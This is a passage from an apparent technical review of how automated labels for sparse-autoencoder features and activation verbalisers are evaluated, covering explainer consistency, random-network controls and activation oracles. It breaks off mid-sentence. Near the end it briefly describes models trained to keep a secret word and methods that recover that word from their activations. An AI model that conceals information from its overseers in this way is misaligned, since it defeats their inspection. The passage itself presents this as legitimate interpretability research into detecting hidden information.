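The most thorough experiment is in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by researchers at ETH Zürich. They aimed to label about 250 SAE features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. The explainers were Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, both small models of broadly similar ability. For each feature, both received the same prompt and the same ten top-activating passages, with the active tokens highlighted.

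Gemini Flash then scored all the labels, including its own, on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages with the strongest activations are the ones that fit the label. The two models' labels had similar average scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score was 0.643 for Gemini Flash's labels and 0.637 for GPT-4o mini's. On Apertus, GPT-4o mini's labels did slightly better on all four scores, so there is no sign that Gemini Flash favoured its own labels.

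Two explainers can have the same average and still do well on different features. To check for this, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features is how much their typical scores differ, and the variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes when the explainer changes. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score whichever model writes the label, and about 0 if a feature's score with one explainer does not help predict its score with the other. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

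The ICC can be low even when explainers disagree little, because it also depends on how much the features' scores differ from one another. Suppose changing the explainer moves scores by about 0.1, which is a variance of 0.01. If the features' typical scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance between features is 0.09 and the ICC is 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the variance between features is 0.0025 and the ICC falls to 0.0025/0.0125, or 0.2, although the explainers are just as consistent.

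The researchers also changed the corpus, the random draw of examples and the wording of the label, one at a time. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer (2 models) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording (original and 3 paraphrases) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |
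| Corpus (4 corpora) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw (5 draws) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |

Detection scores were mostly stable when the explainer changed, but fuzzing scores were not. Fuzzing scores were about as unstable when a model only reworded the label, so their low figures in the top row are very weak evidence about explainers. They averaged between 0.52 and 0.56 in these two tests, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the differences between the labels' scores were mostly noise.

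The second row is also a useful baseline for the other scores. Changing the explainer lowered detection scores only slightly more than paraphrasing did. The gap is much wider for simulation, so the two explainers' labels probably differed in content that matters for predicting how strongly a feature activates.

The detection scores, though good, come from a coarse test. Each label was tested on ten activating and ten random passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the explainer test, the standard deviation across features was also about 0.05, so most features differed from the average by only an answer or two. With so many near-ties, small changes can easily reorder the top features. The study's overlap figures imply that the two explainers' top tens for detection shared one feature on Pythia and three on Apertus. Someone studying only the best-explained features would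 have chosen mostly different ones depending on the explainer.

### Why the examples seem to matter more than the explainer

The values in the bottom two rows of the table are far lower than those in the top row, which suggests that the evidence affects a score more than the explainer does. That may well be true, but the comparison is uneven because the two explainers are similar, while the four corpora range from web text to computer code. Some features are also specific to one kind of text, though the researchers point out that scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

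For the random draws, the researchers picked ten passages from a feature's top hundred, labelled and scored the feature, and repeated this five times. One Pythia feature received almost the same label every time. In the paper, three of the five labels are printed as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The explainer can't be responsible for these differences, which the researchers attribute to the passages used for testing.

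The average scores also varied more between draws than expected. Random choices made separately for each of 150 or more features should nearly cancel out in the average, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus, with the five draws ranked in the same order on both. Something in the procedure, perhaps a single set of random choices applied to every feature, seems to have shifted the scores of whole draws up or down, and such a shift counts as variation within features in the ICC. It can't fully explain the low ICCs, because average detection scores barely moved between draws and the ICC for detection was still only 0.18 and 0.07. But it is a reason not to read the negative ICCs for simulation and purity as a general fact about labels.

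### Stable scores and similar wording

The ETH researchers say they measured whether scores are reliable, not whether labels are true. Two explainers would get the same score if they made the same mistake or different mistakes of equal size.

Gemini Flash gave one Apertus feature four different labels when shown passages from four datasets, though the detection score changed little. With passages from the Pile, it described the feature as headings, titles or introductory sections. With C4 the label was about the physical properties of objects, with Wikipedia the attribution of statements or beliefs, and with GitHub assembly language code. The detection score was 0.60 for the first three labels and 0.65 for the last. A steady score is therefore poor evidence of a steady label, although this example doesn't show disagreement between explainers, since Gemini Flash wrote all four labels.

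The prompt included an instruction to say if the pattern was unclear. None of the 31 example labels in the paper's appendix, including the four for this feature, describes the pattern as unclear.

The researchers also compared the labels' wording. They used a small language model to turn each label into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. Average similarity was 0.94 to 0.95 for paraphrases, 0.88 to 0.89 for labels from different draws, 0.84 to 0.85 for labels from the two explainers, and 0.82 to 0.84 for labels from different corpora. A second measure, which matches the labels word by word, gave similar results.

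They concluded that similar wording does not guarantee similar scores, and the algebra feature alone shows this. The average similarity for the two explainers on the same target model is 0.841, but this is not evidence that they identified the same concepts. The four labels about headings, physical properties, attribution and assembly code have no obvious concept in common, and their average similarity is 0.836.

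Short noun phrases written to the same instructions probably resemble one another whatever they describe, so the similarity score for labels of unrelated features would provide a baseline. The measure can distinguish a paraphrase from a fresh attempt, but it isn't designed to detect contradictions between labels.

### Stronger explainers and longer word lists

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini are so similar in ability that swapping one for the other can't show what a better explainer would add. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared six explainers on SAE features from a small Gemma model, with GPT-4o mini as the scorer. The table gives two of its scores, clarity and purity. Clarity measures whether the feature activates on text that the scorer writes from the label. Purity is the score that the ETH researchers later borrowed.

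| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Stronger explainers wrote better labels, but the gains shrank quickly. The largest was from the 1B model to the 3B model, partly because the 1B model often failed to answer in the required format. Changing the prompt helped about as much as changing the model. When Puri and colleagues raised the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to twenty, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73, roughly the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o.

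The choice of scorer makes the last three rows harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini's labels tied with those of Llama 3.3 70B on purity but scored higher on clarity, the one score for which the scorer has to write new text from the label. GPT-4o mini's labels may be more precise. It may also be easier for GPT-4o mini, as the scorer, to write from labels in its own style. Only testing with a scorer from another model family could separate these two explanations.

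A stronger explainer may still have the same blind spots. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might name only the concept when labeling a feature for that concept in English, but also name the language when labeling an equivalent feature for German. The table provides no evidence that larger explainers avoid this problem. If every explainer omits English because it treats it as the default, swapping one for another will not reveal the omission.

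More recent explainers have raised scores further. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and tested how reliably text written from each label activates the feature. Across two layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini's labels scored between 21 and 34 out of 100, and the two newer models' labels scored between 39 and 56. On Gemma 2 27B the gains were much smaller, and in one layer GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini's. The paper used the labels as Neuronpedia supplied them, so the explainers may also have been given different examples or prompts.

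An older experiment on images changed the explainer's vocabulary as well as the explainer. In 2024, Oikarinen and Weng proposed labeling neurons with weighted sums of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. An image-text model, trained to match pictures with captions, estimates how strongly each concept on a list is present in each picture. The method then finds the few concepts that best predict the neuron's activation. For neurons in a late layer of an image classifier, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.377 with SigLIP as the image-text model and 0.324 with CLIP, an older model.

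Changing the concept list had a slightly smaller effect. The original list of 8,438 concepts scored 0.377, compared with 0.356 for the 20,000 most common English words and 0.338 for the classifier's own 1,000 class names. A longer list does not help if it lacks the right words, and Oikarinen and Weng suggest that common English words include too few of the precise terms needed for these pictures.

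Some of the drop from 0.377 to 0.324 may have come from losing the match between explainer and scorer, not from less accurate labels, because the scorer was also a SigLIP model. When Oikarinen and Weng kept the SigLIP explainer and used CLIP as the scorer, the correlation fell further, to 0.296. With the same change of scorer, labels that the method built from human annotations fell about half as much, from 0.292 to 0.255. CLIP is a weaker scorer in general, which lowers both correlations, but the larger drop for SigLIP's labels suggests that they had benefited from a related scorer.

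### Explainers that resemble the target

Explainers may work best with scorers of their own family, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that they also do better on target models of their own family. Its explainers are verbalisers, which receive the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned several models to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia label, then tested them on 1,550 held-out features of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B.

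In the table, similarity measures how closely the target's features would follow the same pattern in the explainer's own activations. The third column gives another model's rating, out of 100, of how well each answer matches the Neuronpedia label. The last column gives the simulation score, multiplied by 100, when the explainer described a whole activation vector, which it had not been trained to do.

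| Explainer | Similarity to target | Match with existing label | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The three close relatives score almost the same on existing labels, and the 70B model does worse than models a ninth of its size. On whole activations, scores fall steadily as the explainer becomes less similar to the target. Factors other than similarity also matter. When Li and colleagues made Gemma 2 9B the target, its instruction-tuned version scored 57 on existing labels, compared with 43 for the target itself and 34 for Llama 3.1 8B.

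Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to privileged access. In their account, a direction has nearly the same meaning in the activation spaces of closely related models, so an explainer related to the target can interpret it with little training, while an unrelated explainer has to learn how the target's directions correspond to its own. Another possible explanation is that related models share a prior. They learned from similar text and behave similarly, so a related explainer may make good guesses about the target without using the direction at all.

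The 70B model provides the best evidence that an explainer's ability to read the target's activation vectors matters. Its own vectors are longer than the target's, so the researchers put a learned conversion between the two. The 70B model scored 74.1 on existing labels and 33.8 on whole activations when they first trained this conversion to align the two models' activations, but 63.9 and 12.6 when the conversion started from random numbers. The explainer began with the same prior in both runs, and only its ability to read the vectors differed.

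Another of their experiments supports the idea of a shared prior. The researchers took an activation from a model's processing of one sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and inserted it while the model processed "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, Llama got 48.6% of the predictions exactly right and Qwen3 8B got 41.7%. Llama trained without the inserted activation still got 45.2%. With Qwen as the target, the figures were 64.0% for Qwen, 54.1% for Llama and 59.9% for Qwen trained without the activation. Each model therefore kept more than half of its lead without the activation, presumably because it could predict how a model like itself tends to answer.

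Both explanations are probably right, in proportions that depend on the task. Familiarity with the model's habits helps an explainer predict the model's answers about capital cities. An explainer has much less to guess from when it describes an arbitrary direction, and there the evidence favours access. Training the explainers to write labels without seeing the direction would measure how much they can guess.

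Ordinary explainers read example passages rather than vectors. If one did better on a model from its own family, the benefit would have to come from its prior expectations about which concepts that model has learned. Those expectations may be more accurate for a relative, but they would also make the explainer slower to detect features that don't fit them.

### The count that is missing

None of these comparisons reports how often two explainers give one feature incompatible labels, but individual cases are easy to find. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Li and colleagues' explainer described comparisons and contrasts, which fits the feature, but the Neuronpedia label is about technical terms for "computational or algorithmic processes" and does not fit.

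Li and colleagues inspected 100 of their explainer's answers that had received the lowest possible rating for matching the Neuronpedia label. They attributed about 44% of the mismatches to vague or wrong Neuronpedia labels, 27% to mistakes by their explainer, 18% to features too rarely active to describe, and 11% to the model that rated the answers. These figures help explain why two labels disagree, but they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose only answers that had been rated as mismatches.

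To count disagreements between explainers properly, researchers would need to give two explainers the same examples for a random sample of features, then look for passages on which their labels lead to opposite predictions. Running the target model on those passages would show which label fails, or whether both do. One of the explainers should also label every feature twice to measure how often it contradicts itself, because only disagreement beyond that rate would be due to the change of explainer. The features in Kim and colleagues' study would be a good place to start, since they already have labels from three explainers.

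## Labels for networks that have learned nothing

To find out how much a label's score depends on learning, researchers also run the labeling procedure on a network that has learned nothing. A feature may respond to a word just because the word is in the input, and every explainer may label it correctly, so changing the probe dataset or the explainer can't show whether the label describes something the target model learned.

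A network that has learned nothing is a null model, a comparison case that researchers know lacks the structure they are looking for. If a procedure gives equally good labels for a trained and an untrained network, good labels are no evidence that the trained one has learned the concepts they name. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a good label is about as probable whether or not the network has learned anything. Norms for the Rorschach test serve the same purpose by showing how healthy people answer.

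*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on a version of BERT with random weights, and finds apparently significant links between its activations and whether film reviews are positive. A statistical correction would remove those links, but it would not help with label scores, which turned out to be far above chance but no better than a random network's.

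### Random directions in a trained network

In an early comparison, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions in activation space, using networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. They collected the images that most strongly activated each unit or direction. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. One random direction, for example, picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

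They judged this by eye and looked only at top images, which can share a theme in any direction if similar images have similar activations. The networks were also fully trained, so the result suggests that units may not be special but doesn't show whether the networks had learned anything.

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with Network Dissection. They applied a random rotation to a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer but turns each unit into a blend of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the paper, reports large drops whether AlexNet was trained on pictures of places or objects. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that the drop disappears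 in networks without an activation function, the non-linear step that a network applies to each neuron separately. That step may therefore tie concepts to individual neurons, although the networks without it also had far fewer detectors before the rotation.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions by grouping similar activations. These directions scored higher than single neurons on how much their top five images resembled one another. The similarity measure agreed reasonably well with human judgements only in a network's early layers, so the researchers confined most of their analysis to one of those layers.

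### Five versions of one language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network itself in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; final version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each size.

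| Version | Weights | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned ones | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, as above | Random, but always the same for a given token |
| Step 0 | The random values from which training started | Random, but always the same for a given token |
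| Noise input | Learned | New random numbers every time a token occurs |

A model replaces each token with a fixed vector, called an embedding, before its first layer. The last version is a control for the labelling procedure because its features can't respond consistently to any word.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. They covered every layer in the smaller models and every fourth layer in the largest. They drew 100 random features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. They measured the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect scorer.

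In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while those for noise input stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but the gap was smaller in larger models. Detection scores and measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations followed a similar pattern. The findings held for a subset of models when the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much data.

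### How many tokens a feature responds to

The features behind these similar scores were quite different. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activation was spread across tokens by calculating its entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. If all of it falls on "vegetables", H is 0. H rises as more tokens share the activation and as they share it more evenly.

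The paper plots its main results as curves, but it also reports scores and entropies for two randomly chosen features from each SAE in the largest model. Each number in the table is an average over eight of these features.

| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
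| Re-randomised throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise input | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Eight features are too few to rank the versions, but the entropies follow the pattern that Heap and colleagues describe for the full sample. Later features depend less on single tokens in the trained network, while features in the random networks stay simple throughout. In this small sample, the trained network's late features scored lower than those of the random networks, presumably because a feature that responds to one word is easier to describe than one that responds to many.

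Plotting each feature's entropy against its score separates the trained network from the random ones better than the average score does. In the random networks, labels tended to get worse as features responded to more tokens. Some features in the trained network responded to many tokens and still had good labels. One in layer 20 was active on pieces of names such as Dunham and Jolie, and its label, about parts of surnames, scored 0.900.

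Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 on a single-layer model. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which kept the weights but lost their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the result. Many features responded to one token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores also distinguished the trained version of that model from the random one.

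The two studies largely agree about what an untrained network contains but disagree about whether scores distinguish it from a trained one. Model size may explain this, since the gap in Pythia was also widest in the smallest model. Where the SAE was trained may matter too. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer's neurons, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward directly and so makes single-token features easy to find.

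Entropy is only a rough guide to what a network has learned. In one SAE for the trained model, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. These features would have entropy close to 0, although the network could hardly have distinguished the contexts without training. High entropy isn't a sign of learning either, because the features with noise input also had high entropy.

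### Correct labels for an untrained network

Many of the explainer's labels for the random networks are correct, because a random network preserves much of the structure of its input.

Suppose that an input vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, that records which directions are present. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

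Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Each direction has moved, but z is unchanged. An entry in z that stood for the word "vegetables" still does, and an SAE may be able to find its new direction. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through small random networks with such a step, and the outputs were somewhat easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. They leave open whether large random networks mainly preserve sparse structure or add to it.

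In the fully re-randomised Pythia, one feature in layer 24 responded only to the token "vegetables". Its label names that word and scored 0.960. The label describes what the feature does, and a feature for another word would have received another label, so this is not projection. It would be a mistake, though, to infer that the network had learned something about vegetables.

This may be less of a problem outside language. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of networks trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that a rare word is often a concept in itself, while a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to anything rare in the input.

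Some labels describe more than the token, though. A feature in layer 28 of the untrained step 0 network responded only to "old", and its label describes the token as "indicating age". That fits "44-year-old", but the five passages printed with the label also include the names Bartholdy and Euromold. The network could not have learned what "old" means, so the explainer added the reference to age from its own knowledge of English, perhaps because it fit some of the passages. The label still scored 0.971, because the scorer only had to recognise the token. In a trained network, it would be much harder to tell whether a detail like this came from the explainer.

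Some of the printed features are less clear evidence. A label about polite expressions of gratitude scored 0.946, but the passages beside it contain "couple" and French verbs such as "parcourez". A scorer could hardly have predicted those words from that label, so the label may have been based on different passages.

### What the explainer writes about noise

The noise-input version shows what an explainer writes when there is no pattern to find. All 19 labels that Heap and colleagues print for it are about grammar or parts of speech. One reads "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", with a remark about binding phrases together, and others list function words, punctuation, nouns and adjectives. In one label, the explainer admits that no grammatical function stands out. The labels are nearly interchangeable even though the features have nothing in common, as we would expect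 if the explainer were projecting familiar concepts onto them.

This helps explain why Paulo and colleagues' explainer once labelled the food-and-leftovers feature in grammatical terms. The label could have come from an irrelevant regularity in the passages or from the explainer's own habits. Heap and colleagues used a compressed version of the same Llama model, and it described noise in grammatical terms. The explainer's habits are therefore the more likely source, though one case with different passages can't settle the question.

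The paper gives scores for 16 of these labels, and they average 0.49, which is about chance. No label could have done better except by luck, because the input vectors were new random numbers at every token, so the text contained essentially no information about where a feature would be active. The result confirms that the test doesn't accidentally reveal its answers, but it does not show that the scorer can recognise a stock label when the feature does have a pattern.

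All five passages printed for one of the trained network's features, in layer 28, mention the company Procter & Gamble. The explainer wrote that the feature responds to fragments of words, "often function words, articles, or prefixes and suffixes". This label misses the obvious pattern and resembles the labels for noise, but it scored 0.713, well above chance. The marked tokens were fragments of "Procter", so even a vague description helped the scorer.

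### Randomising the autoencoder

A 2026 follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues), kept the target models trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. One version froze the features' directions at random values. Another did the same to the encoder, which largely determines what activates each feature. A third let the directions move, but only a limited distance from their random starting points. On a label test based on the methods of Paulo and colleagues, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

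The frozen SAEs were not entirely random. When only the directions were frozen, training could still adjust when each feature was active, which is what a label describes. In the third version, training could also change the directions considerably, since a direction could keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point while 36% of its squared length came from training. With a frozen encoder, the experiment nearly repeats Szegedy and colleagues' use of random directions, but in a language model. The labels may again have been accurate, because the target model was trained and almost any direction in it may respond to something describable.

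The result undermines the use of scores to show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although their reconstructions captured 71% of the variation in the data.

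Other measures distinguish trained from random networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAEs for a trained and a random GPT-2. Labels for the random network could again get high detection scores, but its features did not recur when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. A feature that recurs is therefore better evidence of learning than one that only has a good label.

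A different way of finding features can also make it easier for a trained model to outscore a null model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's activations, without an SAE. Average scores on three models were 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. An unsupervised search of the random models produced only one feature in 600 attempts, and its tokens, including "widely", "itched" and "installed", had no common meaning. The paper tested only one random initialization of each model, but the gap was consistent enough to show that untrained networks don't yield convincing features under every method.

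### From an average to a single label

Heap and colleagues' comparison is strongest for average scores across a whole set of features. A high average for an SAE does not show that the target model learned the concepts in the labels, since a random network of the same design might score as well. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks have learned, and they tested only one family of models, one training corpus and one explainer.

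The evidence for an individual label can be much stronger than the average suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 features have a high-scoring label in both the trained and the random network. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of learning. But if 20 of the 100 trained features have a high score and also respond to many different tokens, compared with one of the 100 random features, the two properties together have a likelihood ratio of 20.

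This calculation concerns learning, not projection. An explainer can correctly label a feature "vegetables" in a network that has learned nothing, and it can misdescribe a feature that took a lot of training to produce. Two networks would have the same average if every label were accurate, or if the explainer had added the same unsupported details to both and the scorer had ignored them. The average therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are projections.

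## Explainers that read activations directly

Researchers can test for projection directly by giving the explainer and the target model different knowledge and seeing which model's knowledge appears in the explanation. Verbalisers make this possible because they receive an activation instead of example passages and can answer questions about it. Suppose the target has learned that an imaginary woman likes a certain food and the verbaliser has not. If the verbaliser names the food correctly, the information must have come from the activation, barring a lucky guess. If only the verbaliser has learned the fact, a correct answer can't have come from the activation.

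### Three kinds of verbaliser

Patchscopes is the simplest of these methods, and it needs no training when the target and the verbaliser are the same model. Researchers run a sentence through the target and copy the activation at one token. They then insert it into a second run, in which the model is reading a question or an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is". The model continues as if it had computed the activation itself.

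LatentQA adds a training step. Researchers collect activations from conversations in which a hidden instruction tells the assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, then fine-tune the verbaliser to answer questions about the assistant from the activations alone. This verbaliser receives the activations of every token at one layer, which gives it far more information than Patchscopes has.

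Activation oracles extend the training to more kinds of question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, combined the LatentQA conversations with yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. They added a task in which the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations it receives, which any text can supply. The full mixture had about a million examples. To insert an activation v, they add it to the activation h that the oracle has computed at a placeholder token:

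h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers enter the explainer at a similar strength. A question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" follows the placeholders.

### When the input text is enough

Earlier tests of verbalisers often used general knowledge. For example, the target read a text that mentioned a country, and the verbaliser had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. A verbaliser could pass by working out which country the text mentioned and recalling the currency from its own training. Researchers call this text inversion.

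In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the tests required activations by giving the same language model the original text and the question, but no activation. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
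| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbaliser beat the text-only baseline on average. Patchscopes did worst, even though it got one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser and passed if any attempt contained the answer.

Li and colleagues also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions. When the reconstructions used activations from every token of one layer, the average score was again 0.64. LatentQA would therefore score about the same if it worked by inversion, though this does not prove that it does. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists the problem as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

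### Facts that only one model knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about fictional people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the target on invented biographies and interviews, then had it read a prompt about one of these people. They asked for the facts from a verbaliser that had never seen the biographies.

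PersonaQA has three versions. In the original, the facts match stereotypes about the names, so someone with a Japanese-sounding name might come from Japan. The shuffled version assigns the same facts at random. The fantasy version uses made-up names and facts. The table gives Llama's accuracy, averaged over the six facts.

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
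| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Text and question only | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With the original facts, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for reading the target's knowledge. With the shuffled facts, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the verbaliser read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. It was projecting stereotypes about names onto the target, whose training biographies contradicted them.

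Patchscopes kept some accuracy after shuffling mainly on sports and board games, where there are few well-known answers and it had many attempts.

The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence against the verbalisers than they seem, because the right answers are invented words. A verbaliser would have to turn a list of numbers into the spelling of a word it had never seen. One that correctly detected an unfamiliar food but couldn't spell its name would still score zero. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words, and the verbalisers did almost as badly on it.

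The reverse test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on the facts of a larger fantasy set and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. A verbaliser that reported only information from the target model would have scored zero. Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LatentQA 0.27. When both models had been trained on the facts, the averages were 0.35 and 0.24, so the target's training on them seems to have contributed little. Each question in the larger set had at most ten possible answers, so a verbaliser trained on the list could be right by chance fairly often. Even so, the verbalisers supplied the correct answers themselves, because the activations contained none of these facts.

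### What broader training recovered

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles, using their own version of the data because the original was not public. They trained each oracle only on activations from the unaltered model, so it could not learn the invented facts during training. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%.

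Some of the rise may come from better-formatted guesses, since an untrained model often answers badly whatever it is asked. But the oracles also clearly outperformed Patchscopes when they only had to choose between two answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that the activations may encode the facts poorly. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but scored near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

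Stronger evidence comes from models trained to keep a secret. In the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word without saying it. The word isn't in the prompt, so text inversion can't reveal it, and an oracle guessing blindly would have thousands of words to choose from. Oracles still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from the secret-keeping model's, which removes much of what the prompt contributes. A verbaliser that read the difference recovered the secret word for most of the models.

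Verbalisers can therefore report information that only the target contains, but their wrong answers read just like their correct ones. An oracle is not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues observed that it often answers even when its confidence is low. On the shuffled facts, 65% of the answers about Claude Haiku 3.5 were wrong, and most users would have no answer key to check them against.

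### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles learn largely from questions with known answers, and researchers can't write such questions about model states that nobody has identified. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by checking each explanation against the activation. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a closely related method. An NLA replaces a sparse autoencoder's features with an English description, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* explains.

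An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and nothing else. It then produces a vector R(z) that should match h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

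L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point.

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

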